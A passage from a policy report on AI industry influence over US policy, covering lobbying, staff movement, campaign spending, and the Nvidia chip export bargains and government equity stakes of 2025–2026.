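An official who wanted that delay would also need people who understand the models, support from colleagues in security posts, and votes in Congress. AI companies supply much of the expertise, exchange staff with the security agencies, and spend heavily on lobbying and elections. The government can also influence the companies through expertise and staff.

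### Expertise

The most careful study of these channels is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). It draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts including congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think tank researchers. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

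| Channel | Interviews naming it | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Claiming that regulation would lose an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university labs and research centers |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians who want to be seen with technology executives |
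| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |

The numbers reflect where well-placed observers thought the influence was, but they don't measure whether it worked. Most of the interviewees did not believe that American AI policy already reflected capture, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it does. The low figure for donations is also out of date, because the first big AI campaign group didn't exist until August 2025.

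Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also questions whether AI companies would use regulation this way, because technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It adds that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies would all have reasons to pressure a central AI regulator, so the AI industry wouldn't be the only group that might capture it.

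The government depends on the companies because checking a claim about a frontier model requires the model itself, the computers to run it, and staff who know what to look for. No American agency has built such a model, and the companies hold the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training data and the internal test results. When the federal AI Safety Institute began testing frontier models in 2024, it relied on voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access. Officials who recognize the limits of their knowledge will ask someone better informed, and as Dickinson points out, the companies able to advise them have a stake in what they are told.

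A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight over technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more. The staffer also said that offices with more technical staff were less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. The technical staff may have absorbed the industry's outlook, or the extreme proposals may have been bad.

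The US government does not depend entirely on AI companies for expertise. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has knowledge that no AI company can get on its own. In 2025 Anthropic relied on the agency's help to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on AI left a long written list of requests that anyone can compare with what the government later did, whereas interviews can't show whether expert advice changed policy. Congress created the commission in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Five of the fifteen commissioners, including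 Schmidt, came from companies that sell cloud computing to the government. The rest were mostly scientists, investors and former officials.

Schmidt continued to invest in AI companies while he led the commission. The commission met in private until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it was subject to the law requiring advisory committees to hold open meetings. Its final report, published in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long.

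| What the commission recommended | What happened |
|---|---|
| Double non-defense AI research funding every year, to $32 billion in 2026 | Funding grew but stayed far below this |
| Roughly $35 billion for American chip manufacturing | Congress provided about $52 billion in 2022 |
| Limit China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment, together with Japan and the Netherlands | The United States acted in October 2022 and the other two in 2023 |
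| A national pool of computing power and data for researchers | A pilot began in 2024, partly with resources that companies donated |
| A federal academy to train digital experts for government | Congress did not create it |

The commission probably had less influence on the chip subsidies than this suggests, because it was backing a proposal that was already advancing. Members of Congress had introduced the subsidies in 2020, and Congress authorized the program two months before the commission's final report. Chip makers had lobbied for it, and a worldwide chip shortage helped to get it funded.

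The computing pool comes closer to what Stigler described, since it could send public money to the cloud companies whose executives sat on the commission. Expanding the government's own supercomputers might have been cheaper. The academy suggests the opposite of capture, because it would have made the government less dependent on industry for expertise. A commission with five members from cloud companies asked for it, and Congress let it drop.

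There is no known case of conflict between the commission's company members and its security officials. Congress and two government departments chose the commissioners and could have chosen others. The government asked the companies what to do about China, and they advised it to spend more and move faster, which many officials already wanted to hear.

### Movement of staff

People have moved in both directions under both presidents. The list below is a selection of prominent cases, so it can't show how common such moves are.

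| Person | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Researcher at OpenAI, then at a nonprofit | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the National Security Agency | Board of OpenAI, 2024 |
| Sasha Baker | Senior Pentagon policy official under Biden | National security policy at OpenAI |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology director on Biden's National Security Council | National security policy at Anthropic, 2025 |
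| Michael Kratsios | Acting Pentagon research chief, then Scale AI | White House science director, 2025 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI adviser, 2025 |
| Michael Obadal | Anduril | Undersecretary of the Army, 2025 |

Several of Biden's security officials joined AI labs when they left office. Trump's appointees more often came from industry, but mostly from investors and military suppliers. This matters because the labs and their investors don't always want the same policy. A Pentagon staffed largely by former Anduril employees would benefit Anduril, but not necessarily OpenAI.

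AI companies that hire from government gain knowledge of how agencies work, personal contacts and sometimes a security clearance, while the government hires people from the companies who can understand a technical paper. Wei and colleagues give an example of how a company may have benefited. After a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a Microsoft policy executive, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The extra seat gave Microsoft more access, but there is no sign that it changed a bill. People interviewed for the study disagreed about whether the revolving door was a serious problem yet. One expected it to approach the scale seen in the defense industry once a single line of regulation could determine whether a company succeeded or failed.

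To show capture through a job move, someone would have to find a decision an official made in office, show that it departed from what the official or the agency had previously favored, and connect it to a past or future employer. Nobody seems to have done this for the people in the table. Anthropic's experience also suggests that hiring former officials has limits. Chhabra's contacts were with an administration that had left office, and the next one still declared the company a supply chain risk.

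Companies can also pay for staff who work elsewhere. One of the experts interviewed in 2024 said that some government roles exist only if a third party funds them, and that companies can provide that funding. Anthropic is spending $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser in Trump's first term, describes this as a way to build political leverage in the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left* (2026), but he doesn't name a policy that any of these nonprofits has changed.

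### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was then advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology. The officers skip the usual basic training, serve around 120 hours a year and keep their civilian jobs.

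On the capture reading, the Army gave rank and inside knowledge to people whose employers sell to it. An adviser can help an employer without promoting a particular product. If Army planners come to think their main problem is a shortage of commercial software, every software company benefits. The Army said it would keep the four out of matters involving their own companies, but this would prevent only the more obvious kind of conflict of interest.

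The enlistment reading applies almost literally here, because the executives swore an oath, answer to superior officers while on duty, and can be called up as reservists. Their appointment also signaled to Silicon Valley engineers that military work was now respectable, after Google employees had forced the company out of a Pentagon drone project in 2018. If the army wanted to change the companies' culture, this was an inexpensive way to do it.

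Only a case in which the Army and a company wanted different things would help distinguish capture from enlistment. It would be evidence of capture if the Army dropped a requirement that its own specialists supported and Palantir disliked. It would be evidence of enlistment if OpenAI built something for the Army that it would otherwise have refused to build. There is no record of either happening.

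Palantir signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion with the Army less than two months after Sankar's commission. The timing is weak evidence that the commission influenced the deal, because such agreements take a long time to negotiate and this one combined 75 existing contracts. Palantir's most instructive victory came after it sued the Army in 2016 for refusing to consider its commercial software. The company and the Army openly wanted different things, and Palantir won in court with nobody in uniform on its side.

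### Lobbying

Companies must report their federal lobbying every quarter. The second quarter of 2026 is the latest for which this report has separate figures for all four companies. They come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Company | April to June 2026 | Subjects, among others |
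|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Children's safety online, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defense procurement |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Chip exports |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, barely more than the $5.8 million that *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) gives for the same quarter a year earlier. Combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia is growing much faster. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, puts it at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, up 61% from a year earlier and 23% from the previous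 quarter.

These totals aren't quite consistent. If $7.5 million is a 23% increase, the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the figures in the table add up to $4.42 million. POGO may be counting filings by outside lobbying firms that the other reports leave out. Its growth rates are probably more reliable than its totals.

The number of people involved may be more informative than the money. Fortune (2026) calculated that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found 68 lobbyists who mentioned data centers in their filings in 2022 and more than 400 in 2025. Some lobbyists work against the AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that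 Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, some of it from a music industry that was fighting the AI companies.

Lobbying filings list subjects but don't divide the money among them, so nobody can say how much of Meta's budget concerns national security. They also omit what lobbyists asked for and how officials replied. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Nvidia's lobbying budget grew sevenfold to $4.9 million in 2025. It takes Stigler's shortcut of judging influence by who gained when it says that big spenders "have been rewarded" with policies such as the reversal on chip sales to China.

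High lobbying spending can be a sign of weakness, because companies in trouble hire lobbyists. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. During those six months, the Pentagon blacklisted the company and the Commerce Department put export controls on its models, even though export controls were among its main lobbying issues. OpenAI's highest quarterly lobbying spending up to then also coincided with government delays to its newest model.

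### The order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

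Much of the industry had wanted relief from state AI laws all year. OpenAI had asked for it in March, and Andreessen Horowitz and Meta were pushing in the same direction. That spring the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. In the autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill. The executive order followed within days. David Sacks, who had come to the White House from venture capital, was one of its chief advocates.

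By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is one of the better cases for capture. Carpenter suggests basing the public interest baseline on what Congress is willing to enact. Congress had twice refused, and the order moved policy toward what the industry wanted. The intent is also clear, but there isn't evidence that the industry caused the change. Trump had been calling for a single federal standard since July, and his advisers believed that state rules would slow the country down against China. Because the White House and most of the companies agreed, the order doesn't show which of them was in charge. The July vote is more informative because the companies faced opposition from senators of both parties, and almost the entire chamber voted against them.

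The industry wasn't united, since Anthropic had publicly opposed the ten-year ban. An executive order also can't repeal a state law. Later that December, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its author in the state assembly, Alex Bores, was by then running for Congress.

### Election spending

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to campaign groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the groups are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the two main networks. OpenAI's president and some of its investors fund Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation.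 Public First, which says it wants tighter rules, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Earle calls the group a super PAC, but Sledge describes it as a nonprofit and says Anthropic has barred it from spending the money on elections.

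The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Bores, in New York's 12th congressional district. He lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, in June. Leading the Future had set out to defeat Bores, who wrote a state AI safety law, so in this race the spending to support him failed. Earle puts the effort by groups with ties to Anthropic at $10 million.

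It is hard to say how much the money mattered. Lasher had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the district's retiring congressman, and might have won without help from AI investors. Bores's law had already been enacted. If the spending was meant to frighten other politicians away from AI regulation, it seems to have backfired, since the fight made the issue much better known. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis, quotes Bores saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

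Leading the Future then became cautious. By late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by Sledge's count, and Leading the Future still had about $34 million in cash.

The November results were bad for the AI industry, but the figure most people quote exaggerates its losses. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calculated that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, having spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that money came from crypto. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $58.6 million to three crypto defeats. Of the $250 million the two industries spent in total, about $170 million came from crypto groups and roughly $80 million from AI groups.

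The evidence about AI is better. AI super PACs lost their largest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the result "a crushing blow", but as Leading the Future's rival it had a strong reason to say so. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger about data centers helped Democrats in some key races.

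Winning percentages are a poor measure of a group's influence. White shows that the main crypto group, Fairshake, won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Supporting safe candidates makes a group look powerful and may earn some gratitude. White argues that much of Fairshake's hold over Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of it, much as it does for the armed sentry in Bachrach and Baratz's example. A super PAC's money can deter lawmakers from writing a bill even if the group never spends it. If so, the industry lost influence as well as money in November, because lawmakers who have just seen a threat fail are less likely to fear it.

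### From access to influence

Money, personnel and expertise all give companies access to officials. To show that access led to influence, an investigator would need to know what the official intended before the contact, what the company asked for, and whether the decision then moved toward that request. The investigator would also need to show that other explanations, such as a new fact, a court ruling, or a request from someone more important, were weaker.

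Campaign Legal Center writes that the industry's gifts to Trump after the 2024 election brought "clear 'returns'" in policy, but the order of events doesn't establish this. Trump did repeal Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, but the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, months before the inauguration fund opened. Sacks had also hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco that June. Donations that summer could have prompted the promise, the promise could have attracted donations, or a shared dislike of Biden's rules could have led to both.

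The Senate vote on state laws, where influence failed, meets more of these conditions than most of the industry's victories. OpenAI's 2017 pitch to intelligence officials also failed. Among the successes, Nvidia's chief executive argued to Trump in person for chip sales, and Trump's earlier policy is on record. The phone calls that stopped a planned executive order in May 2026 are the best candidate, because the order was already drafted and the calls came just before Trump dropped it.

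## Chip sales to China and government stakes in AI companies

The Trump administration has given companies things they need in exchange for cash or shares. It tightened limits on chip sales to China in April 2025. It then loosened them that summer and again in December, each time asking for a share of the sales revenue. The government also holds about a tenth of the chip maker Intel, and Trump has talked about taking shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

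### The controls before anyone paid for a license

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it planned to refuse nearly every application. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. A year later the Commerce Department rewrote the limits to cover those versions too, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had much less processing power but enough memory bandwidth to run trained models well. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) counts several such rounds since 2022.

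Nvidia and the government disagreed in these years, and the government got the rules it wanted. Nvidia kept finding products it could legally sell, but in doing so it was adapting to policy rather than influencing it.

Nvidia did better with the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide limits that Biden's officials issued in their last days in office and that Nvidia denounced. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. According to Asia Times, this opened a loophole that let Chinese technology companies buy banned chips through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued guidance against the practice on May 31, 2026. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023". If that is right, buyers and sellers spent a year unsure whether an existing security rule applied. Carpenter and Moss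 call this kind of weak enforcement corrosive capture when an industry brings it about, but there is no evidence that Nvidia or anyone else asked for the confusion.

### The H20 bargain

In early April 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, the first known time he had access to Trump over the H20 chip. Despite this access, the government told Nvidia days later that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

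Huang met Trump again on July 10, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. People who call chip policy captured have this sequence in mind. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the H20 was part of a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare earth magnets. By his account, the government was allowing the sales in exchange for something it wanted from China, and Nvidia happened to want the sales too. Some of Trump's advisers favored the sales because they thought weaker American chips would keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei's.

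Nobody mentioned a payment until August, when Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue and Huang had talked him down to 15%. By Trump's account, the government demanded the payment, although Nvidia had asked for the permission. AMD, which had a similar chip, got the same terms.

The deal was unusually informal. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China. Nvidia warned investors that such a request could lead to lawsuits.

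The licensed sales brought in little money. A few Chinese customers had licenses by late August, but Nvidia's results for the quarter included no H20 sales to China, Fortune noted in a separate article. By November, Nvidia had made about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarizes the company's filing. Fifteen percent of that is $7.5 million.

### The H200 decision

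The H200 is several times as powerful as the H20. On December 8, 2025, five days after another meeting with Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Huang had reportedly pressed him that autumn to allow a version of Blackwell, but senior advisers talked Trump out of it.

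The details are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. (The bureau is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.) Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse an application. Now they would consider each one on its merits if the chip fell under set limits on processing power and memory speed, and if the exporter met several conditions:

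- Sales to China of a given chip may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.
- Exports may not delay any American order or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that banned parties can't use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

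The last condition is also how the government collects its money. Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so they must be imported to reach a laboratory in the United States, and they owe a 25% tariff on entry. Charging the money as an import tariff probably also avoids a legal problem, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for a license. The bureau did not have to invite public comments on the rule, so there is no docket showing which companies asked for which conditions.

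The official reason for the change was security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) quotes Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler as saying that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The volume cap and the customer screening fit that reason reasonably well, but the tariff doesn't. Charging Nvidia 25% does not reduce any danger from H200s in China. And if the sales help the United States by keeping Chinese developers on American chips, the government should want Nvidia to sell many of them, but a tariff makes each sale less attractive.

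In its filing for the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia (2026) reports that it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers, so it bears the whole cost and the chips are no more expensive in China. This weakens one possible defense of the tariff, that it discourages sales without banning them, much as a tax discourages smoking. The tariff would work best that way if Chinese buyers paid more.

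Actual sales have again been small. The government has licensed limited quantities for specific customers, and Nvidia has shipped only a fraction of them because Beijing restricts the purchases. H200 sales to China were less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in that quarter, and earlier in the year the company wrote off $400 million for H200s it no longer expected to sell. By November, Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from selling data center computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

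The administration tightened the rules again on November 16, 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), exporters now need a license to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and Chinese firms may not rent large quantities of the chips they are forbidden to buy.

| Date | Decision | What Nvidia wanted | Who prevailed |
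|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | Limits on advanced chips, later tightened | Looser limits | Government |
| April 2025 | License required for the H20 | Free sale | Government |
| May 2025 | Worldwide limits dropped | The same | No conflict with the new administration |
| July and August 2025 | H20 allowed in return for 15% | Sales without a charge | Each got part |
| Late 2025 | Blackwell chips stay banned | Some Blackwell sales, reportedly | Government |
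| December 2025 | H200 allowed in return for 25% | Sales without a charge | Each got part |
| November 2026 | Licenses for Southeast Asia, limits on renting | Not clear | Government |

Nvidia's mixed record is hard to reconcile with a simple account of industry capture. The table is also evidence against the claim by proponents of "soft nationalization" that officials steadily tighten their control as AI becomes more important, because officials twice loosened an existing restriction after Nvidia asked them to.

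### What $1 billion of sales is worth to each side

Suppose Nvidia sells $1 billion of chips. Across the company, its production costs are about 25% of revenue and its income tax is 16.5% of profit. The table applies those averages to three kinds of sale, in millions of dollars. It leaves out research and salaries, treats all the income tax as American, and assumes that customs officials value the chips at the price the Chinese buyer pays.

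| | No special charge | 15% of revenue | 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing the chips | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Government's cut | 0 | 150 | 250 |
| Income tax on what remains | 124 | 99 | 83 |
| **Nvidia keeps** | **626** | **501** | **417** |
| **Government gets in total** | **124** | **249** | **333** |

Nvidia would much rather pay nothing, but $417 million is still much better than no sale. A company can therefore lobby hard for permission to sell even if it has to pay heavily for it, so the tariff doesn't prove that Nvidia lacked influence.

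The tariff gives the government a financial reason to approve sales to China. The Treasury gets $333 million when the chips go to China and $124 million when the same chips go to an American data center that owes no tariff. An official who refuses the next license gives up the $333 million at once. Refusing leaves China's military or its AI labs with somewhat less computing power some years later, but nobody could trace that to a single license. Better chips also cost more, so a percentage tariff brings in more money as the quality of the chips rises, which is what the controls are supposed to limit.

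This incentive is easy to exaggerate. The official who reviews an application isn't paid more for approving it, and the sums are currently trivial for a government that collects more than $5 trillion a year. Nvidia's H200 sales to China were less than 1% of its data center revenue in the July quarter, or less than about $890 million, so the 25% tariff on them came to less than $223 million. The incentive would be stronger if Beijing opened the market, which Huang has put at about $50 billion a year. A 25% tariff on that amount would raise $12.5 billion. Pressure to approve sales is also more likely to come from Trump than from the licensing office, because he is the one who talks about the government's cut as an achievement.

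### Opposition in Congress

Opposition to the sales comes from both parties and from part of the AI industry. In late 2025 senators tried to use the annual defense bill to make chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon supported the proposal, which would have helped them as buyers of chips. Nvidia and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final bill. The bureau's January rule adopted a milder version of it.

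Three proposals in the defense bill for 2027 go further:

- A bill by Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, would require technology that tracks the location of advanced chips, and would make exporters report chips that go astray. A House committee approved a similar version by 42 votes to 0.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and would apply American controls to their firms if they refused.
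- The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two chip makers asked the Trump administration to get the chip provisions removed or softened. *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a September letter in which industry groups urged Congress to keep the Cotton bill out. The group that led the letter includes Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google among its members. The groups argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology does harm. Anthropic was the notable exception to this campaign.

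OpenAI's membership in the trade group is a little awkward, because in 2025 it asked the government to keep the ban on selling advanced chips to China, and in the summer of 2026 it was reportedly offering the government a share of the company. But a member company may not agree with every letter the group writes.

At a news conference during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress should set chip policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China that include technology executives. Her argument applies to the payments too, because a president can sell a permission only if the law lets him grant or refuse it. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, Trump will have no Blackwell licenses to offer until the act expires.

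A White House spokesperson rejected the charge that the administration has been soft, telling Roll Call that it has "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". The spokesperson also accused Democrats of standing by while Biden's officials let critical technologies flow overseas. Biden's administration did let Nvidia sell certain chips in China.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Congress to pass three measures strengthening export controls by the end of 2026. McGuire worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, so he is not a neutral observer of Trump's changes. If the measures pass, chip makers will have lost an open dispute over something very important to them. If congressional leaders quietly remove them, as they did in 2025, the case for industry capture will be stronger.

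### Huang's return and his testimony

Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a woman whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information.

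Eleven days later, Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring Huang back. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) describes a weekend of planning by administration officials, who gave the company assurances. *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Trump called into a board meeting to argue for Huang. Nvidia said its board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident his return posed no security risk. Federal authorities were still investigating.

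The government seems to have won this conflict, since the board had let Huang go and reversed itself when Trump wanted him back, but the directors may have wanted him back too. Nvidia's share price had fallen, and it jumped by more than 30% on the news of the reversal. *Trump Gave Nvidia's Board The National Security 'Assurance' It Needed* (Shalev, 2026) also reports that Trump told CNBC the board had asked for the assurance on security. In that version, the directors had largely decided to bring Huang back and needed someone to shield them from blame.

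The government's strategic aim is unclear. When a reporter asked whether the falling share price had influenced him, Trump replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term" (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Shalev also cites a Washington Post finding that Trump's accounts held between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia shares at the end of August. This doesn't prove that the shares affected his decision, but it raises the possibility of a private motive. Neither reading covers such a motive, because capture concerns the industry's interest and enlistment concerns the state's.

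On December 3 Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), argued that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, as long as Americans get the best chips first. It also said that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that under questioning he said he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, further down the supply chain where the company can't see. Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called his support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable".

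Huang also described Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia technology that helps locate chips, and said that not every customer or country would accept it. The Cotton bill would require location tracking on all advanced chips. Nvidia offers this safeguard voluntarily, while groups that represent the company lobby against making it mandatory. This is common in regulated industries, and it suggests that Nvidia objects more to losing control over the safeguard than to the technology.

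The hearing did not settle how many chips reached China. McGuire points out that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, when it had no customers and little money. Companies then shipped it billions of dollars' worth of chips without a license because it was formally a Singapore firm. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's customers. McGuire concludes that the government left too much of the enforcement to private companies. A Justice Department official said on the day of the hearing that there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

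The senators did not treat the administration as an opponent of the company. Huang told them that Trump phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick, who is in charge of chip licenses, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

### Stakes in AI companies

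The Intel stake is the only completed ownership deal among these cases. It began on August 7, 2025, when Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past investments in Chinese firms. Tan visited the White House four days later, and by August 22 the government had agreed to take about 10% of the company. Trump said Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

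Intel gave the government shares in return for Trump's approval and about $8.9 billion, which the company was already due to receive as grants, mostly under the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. The government gained a financial interest in Intel but little control over it, because it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution", he told reporters (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Lichtenberg attributes the idea to domestic pressure. Trump's supporters were angry about jobs, copyright and the power of a few technologists, and Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar argument for public ownership days before. China plays little part in this explanation.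 Taking shares to calm voters is not enlistment as defined here, because the company isn't serving a strategic aim.

About four weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea that all leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to a public fund, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Giving up equity alone would put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but a levy on every leading lab would take the same share from its competitors. Altman may have wanted to share the wealth from AI, or to settle for 5% before somebody demanded more.

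Trump returned to the subject in a TIME interview published on October 1. He ruled out nationalizing the labs, but when asked why the government didn't take shares as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump also said the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. If that figure is right, the shares are worth nearly eight times what the government paid. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a government stake in the company.

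| Arrangement | Who proposed it | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of H20 revenue | Government demanded 20%, Nvidia bargained | Agreed, but with almost no sales |
| 25% on H200 sales | Government | Yes, as a tariff |
| 10% of Intel | Government | Yes |
| Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Trump, in remarks to reporters | No |
| 5% of every leading lab | OpenAI, reportedly | No |

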